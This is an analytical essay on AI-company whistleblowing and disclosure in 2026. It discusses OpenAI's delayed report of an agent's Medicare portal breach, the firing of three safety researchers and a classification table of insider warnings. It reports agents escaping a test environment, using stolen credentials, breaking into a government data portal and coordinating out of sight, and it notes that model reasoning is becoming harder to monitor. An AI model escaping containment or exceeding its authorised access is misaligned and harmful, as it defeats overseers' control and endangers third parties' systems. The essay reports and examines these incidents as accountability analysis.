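Some of the most alarming facts of 2026 became public without a departing insider revealing them. In July, OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

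*OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such behaviour and described six new incidents. These reports are unusually credible because the company had little reason to invent them. But they are weak evidence about what OpenAI hasn't reported, because outsiders can't list the test runs it might have left out. Earlier that month, outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents coordinating on a disused German wiki.

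Two employees may also have warned OpenAI executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Twenty House Democrats made this claim, citing *The New York Times*, in a 29 October letter to Altman that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August.

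If this account is accurate, the case looks like a hidden internal estimate, because the employees had named a specific weakness before anyone exploited it and the company didn't tell Congress about their warning. OpenAI supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On the day the lawmakers sent their letter, it said its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. But engineers who already know how a break-in happened can build a monitor that catches it, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one.

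### When delay becomes concealment

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but the Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

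| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |
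| 25 September | The prime minister has announced the breach | 98 |

OpenAI probably wasn't concealing the incident during the first 54 days, because it doesn't seem to have known about it. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. The delay is still alarming, because a company can't disclose or stop a break-in by its own agent if it hasn't noticed it.

OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to defend. The agent had found a security hole in someone else's server, and a criminal could have used it during that time. OpenAI may have needed time to check what it had found, but a one-paragraph warning in August would have let the agency close the hole.

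Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI had written to a general address rather than calling a senior official. But the agency had set up that inbox for the public to report security problems. In the email, OpenAI also said that one of its models was responsible, described what the model had done, and offered a briefing, which a company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to do.

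Australia's government was also slow. Its security staff took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. If staying silent for two weeks while checking the facts counts as concealment, then the Australian government concealed the breach too.

Delay becomes concealment when someone knows the fact, has no good reason to wait, and keeps it from people who would expect to hear it. An email proposing to hold the Medicare news until after a product launch would be strong evidence of concealment. So would a public assurance in late August that OpenAI's agents had not broken into any government systems. Neither has come out so far, so the 29-day delay looks more like carelessness. OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the public about the 2023 break-in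 at all, which makes that case closer to concealment, even though less seems to have been at stake.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

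OpenAI said it had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how the three researchers handled sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising concerns. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the inquiry began with a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article said Astra's design made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

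Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the article, which they said damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said a manager had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

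OpenAI and the fired employees also disagree about what the company told them. Korbak wrote that managers told him, but not in writing, that they were firing him over how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it gave Fortune its reasons. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that the misconduct went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

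The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three fired safety researchers mishandled. The company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom.

The known facts don't strongly favour either side. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who discuss sensitive subjects use them routinely. OpenAI had let Redwood examine records of the Hugging Face break-in, so contact with someone at Redwood isn't suspicious on its own. All three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower development in September, which might suggest retaliation. But Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, and the company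 evidently didn't fire them all.

Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have left records. OpenAI could release them with her consent.

The letter revealed no hidden danger either. Its main technical claim is that people are losing the ability to monitor advanced models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist had already said this was "trending in a negative direction", and the company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to back away from outside auditors. In November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The agreements are some evidence against that fear, but they don't show how much the assessors will see.

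### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

AIWI has published 22 cases, six with named insiders and 16 with anonymous ones. It sorts the named insiders' concerns into product safety risks and suppression of knowledge about AI risks. These categories describe the subject of a warning more than the basis for it. AIWI puts Haugen under product safety, although she is the clearest example of someone who exposed what a company hid. It puts Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter under suppression, although the signers were mostly worried about future catastrophe.

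The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five Elon Musk's xAI. Several involve facts that a regulator could check. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models, not the ones it released. A regulator could confirm both claims from test logs, but whether a few days of testing is enough is a matter of judgment.

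OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents, then used it to work out which employees could have seen the information in news articles. If staff believe this, fewer of them will leak, so disclosures could fall even if there is just as much to disclose.

AIWI advocates for whistleblowers, and it chose these cases from more than 70 it found in public sources. It invited the insiders to review their case studies but didn't ask any of the companies for comment. It reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts extra public scrutiny as an effect. Its set of cases, like Beri and Baker's sample, also probably misses insiders whom everyone ignored. The set is useful as a catalogue of allegations, but it can't show how often AI companies hide things or how often insiders are right.

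### Fifteen AI cases sorted by type

The table applies the three sorting questions to 15 warnings from 2024 to 2026. It classifies each claim separately, so Kokotajlo appears three times. It leaves out the Medicare breach and the other incidents that OpenAI reported itself, because no insider revealed them. A question mark marks an uncertain placement.

| Who and what | Checkable today? | Did the company know? | Withheld or denied? | Type |
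|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named departures** | | | | |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: OpenAI is unprepared for AGI | No | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: secret exit agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revealed concealment |
| Kokotajlo, 2024: Bing tests without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Broken undertaking |
| Leike, 2024: safety comes second to products | Mostly no | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
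| Brundage, 2024: no lab is ready for AGI | No | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
| Adler, 2025: the race is too risky | No | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
| Cunningham, 2025: slanted economic research | Partly | Probably | Disputed | Hidden internal estimate? |
| Sharma, 2026: the world is in peril | No | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
| Coxon, 2026: AI companies are gambling with lives | No | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
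| Robinson, 2026: OpenAI takes too little care | Mostly no | – | – | Disputed risk judgment |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026: models are getting too hard to monitor | Partly | Yes | No | Disputed risk judgment? |
| **Anonymous leaks** | | | | |
| OpenAI, 2024: Superalignment's missing computing power | Yes, from internal records | Yes | Unclear | Broken undertaking? |
| OpenAI, 2024: the 2023 break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revealed concealment? |
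| Meta, 2025: rules that let chatbots flirt with minors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revealed concealment |
| OpenAI, 2026: two employees' warnings about monitoring | Yes, that they gave them | Yes | Apparently | Hidden internal estimate? |

The Meta case comes from AIWI's anonymous set. Somebody leaked a 200-page internal document that the company's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed passages from it.

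| Type | Named departures | Anonymous leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed concealment | 1 | 2 (1 uncertain) |
| Disputed risk judgment | 8 (1 uncertain) | 0 |
| Hidden internal estimate | 1 (uncertain) | 1 (uncertain) |
| Broken undertaking | 1 | 1 (uncertain) |

Eight of the 11 claims from named departures are disputed risk judgments, compared with none of the four leaks. Some of that difference arises because reporters will cover a well-known researcher's opinion when he resigns over it, while an unnamed employee usually needs to provide a fact to get coverage. The difference also depends on which cases the table includes. Adding the dozens of worried employees whom Axios interviewed anonymously would put a disputed risk judgment among the leaks.

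The count of checkable claims from named former employees depends heavily on one person, Kokotajlo. He made both of the claims that the companies later confirmed, and he could speak freely because he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.
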